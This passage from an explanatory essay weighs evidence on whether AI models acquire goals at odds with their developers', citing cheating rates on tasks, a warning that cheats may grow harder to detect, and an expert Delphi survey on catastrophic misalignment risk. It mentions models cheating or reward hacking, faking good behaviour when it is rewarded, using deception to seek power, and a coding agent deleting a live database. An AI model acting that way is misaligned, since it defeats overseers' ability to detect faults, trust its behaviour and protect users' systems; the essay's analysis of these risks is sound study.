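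The expected harm from cheating can also grow while cheating becomes less frequent. The AI Security Institute warned that cheating could do more harm as models improve, even if it became no more frequent, because better models could find cheats that are harder to detect and more damaging when they work. If developers cut the rate of cheating from 4% to 1% of tasks while the typical harm from a cheat grew a hundredfold, the expected harm per task would be 25 times as large.

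The good behaviour of current models is also evidence. They help very large numbers of people and rarely cheat on the tasks Gray Swan set them. This would be surprising if training nearly always produced goals unrelated to what developers wanted, and less surprising if it produced mostly useful goals with some faults. But a model that had learned when good behaviour is rewarded could also behave this way, so the record favours mixed goals over wholly unrelated ones only to the extent that the models aren't faking good behaviour.

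### What experts expect

Researchers can't determine from current products what more powerful systems will do, so they have also asked experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

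One of the risks was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Its definition covered both faults that people introduce during design, such as reward hacking, and systems that use deception to seek power. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, and 125 claimed expertise in this one.

For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for four of the risks.

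| Risk | No new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI goals in conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The 17% covers any outcome that Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic, which meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy or privacy. It is therefore not an estimate of the chance that an AI will take over. A badly designed trading system could cause losses that large without having anything its owners would recognise as a goal. One participant expected many narrow systems, each pursuing something like profit or user engagement, to cause many smaller harms, and thought this more likely within five years than a single hostile superintelligence.

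Some participants denied that AI has goals of its own. One wrote that AI does harm because of "human values imprinted into the model". Another thought that no AI was yet advanced enough to create its own goals. Saeri and colleagues don't count how many people held such views, so it's unclear how common they were.

Another participant replied that this takes the word "goal" too literally, and gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's live database while working through a list of subtasks it has written for itself. The agent is pursuing something its user doesn't want, regardless of what, if anything, goes on in its mind. But a single deletion might only be a mistake, and would not establish a goal in CeSIA's sense.

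The denial also matters less to the question of mixed goals than it first seems, because human values imprinted on a model would include cruelty as well as kindness.

### Why surveys measure opinion

The averages reflect the beliefs of a particular group in late 2025. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers. Of the participants whose region is known, 79% lived in Europe or North America.

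Experts on a risk aren't necessarily good at forecasting it. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Forecasts from such tournaments for catastrophes by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%, though one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million. The gap between experts and forecasters therefore comes partly from the questions asked and partly from who answered them, in unknown proportions.

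Small choices of wording can also change the results. Saeri and colleagues first planned to count any financial loss above $10 billion as catastrophic. They raised the threshold to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some existing harms, such as cybercrime, already exceeded the original figure. They also deliberately left "precautions" vague, so participants may have imagined quite different policies.

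An average also hides disagreement. If nine people give a catastrophe a 1% chance and a tenth gives it 89%, the average is 9.8%, an estimate none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that participants differed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and that they disagreed more about risks such as misalignment, which have no historical record to base estimates on. Surveying more people would measure average opinion more precisely, but not the risk itself. Feedback between rounds can correct misunderstandings, but it also makes the final answers less independent.

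Events up to 2030 will do little to show who was right. Suppose one expert gives a 17% chance of catastrophe and another gives 1%. If no catastrophe happens, that outcome favours the second expert by a factor of only about 1.2, because the first gave it a probability of 83% and the second 99%. The survey question also covers AI of any ability and only the years up to 2030, so participants could agree completely about those five years and still disagree about what goals a superintelligence would have.
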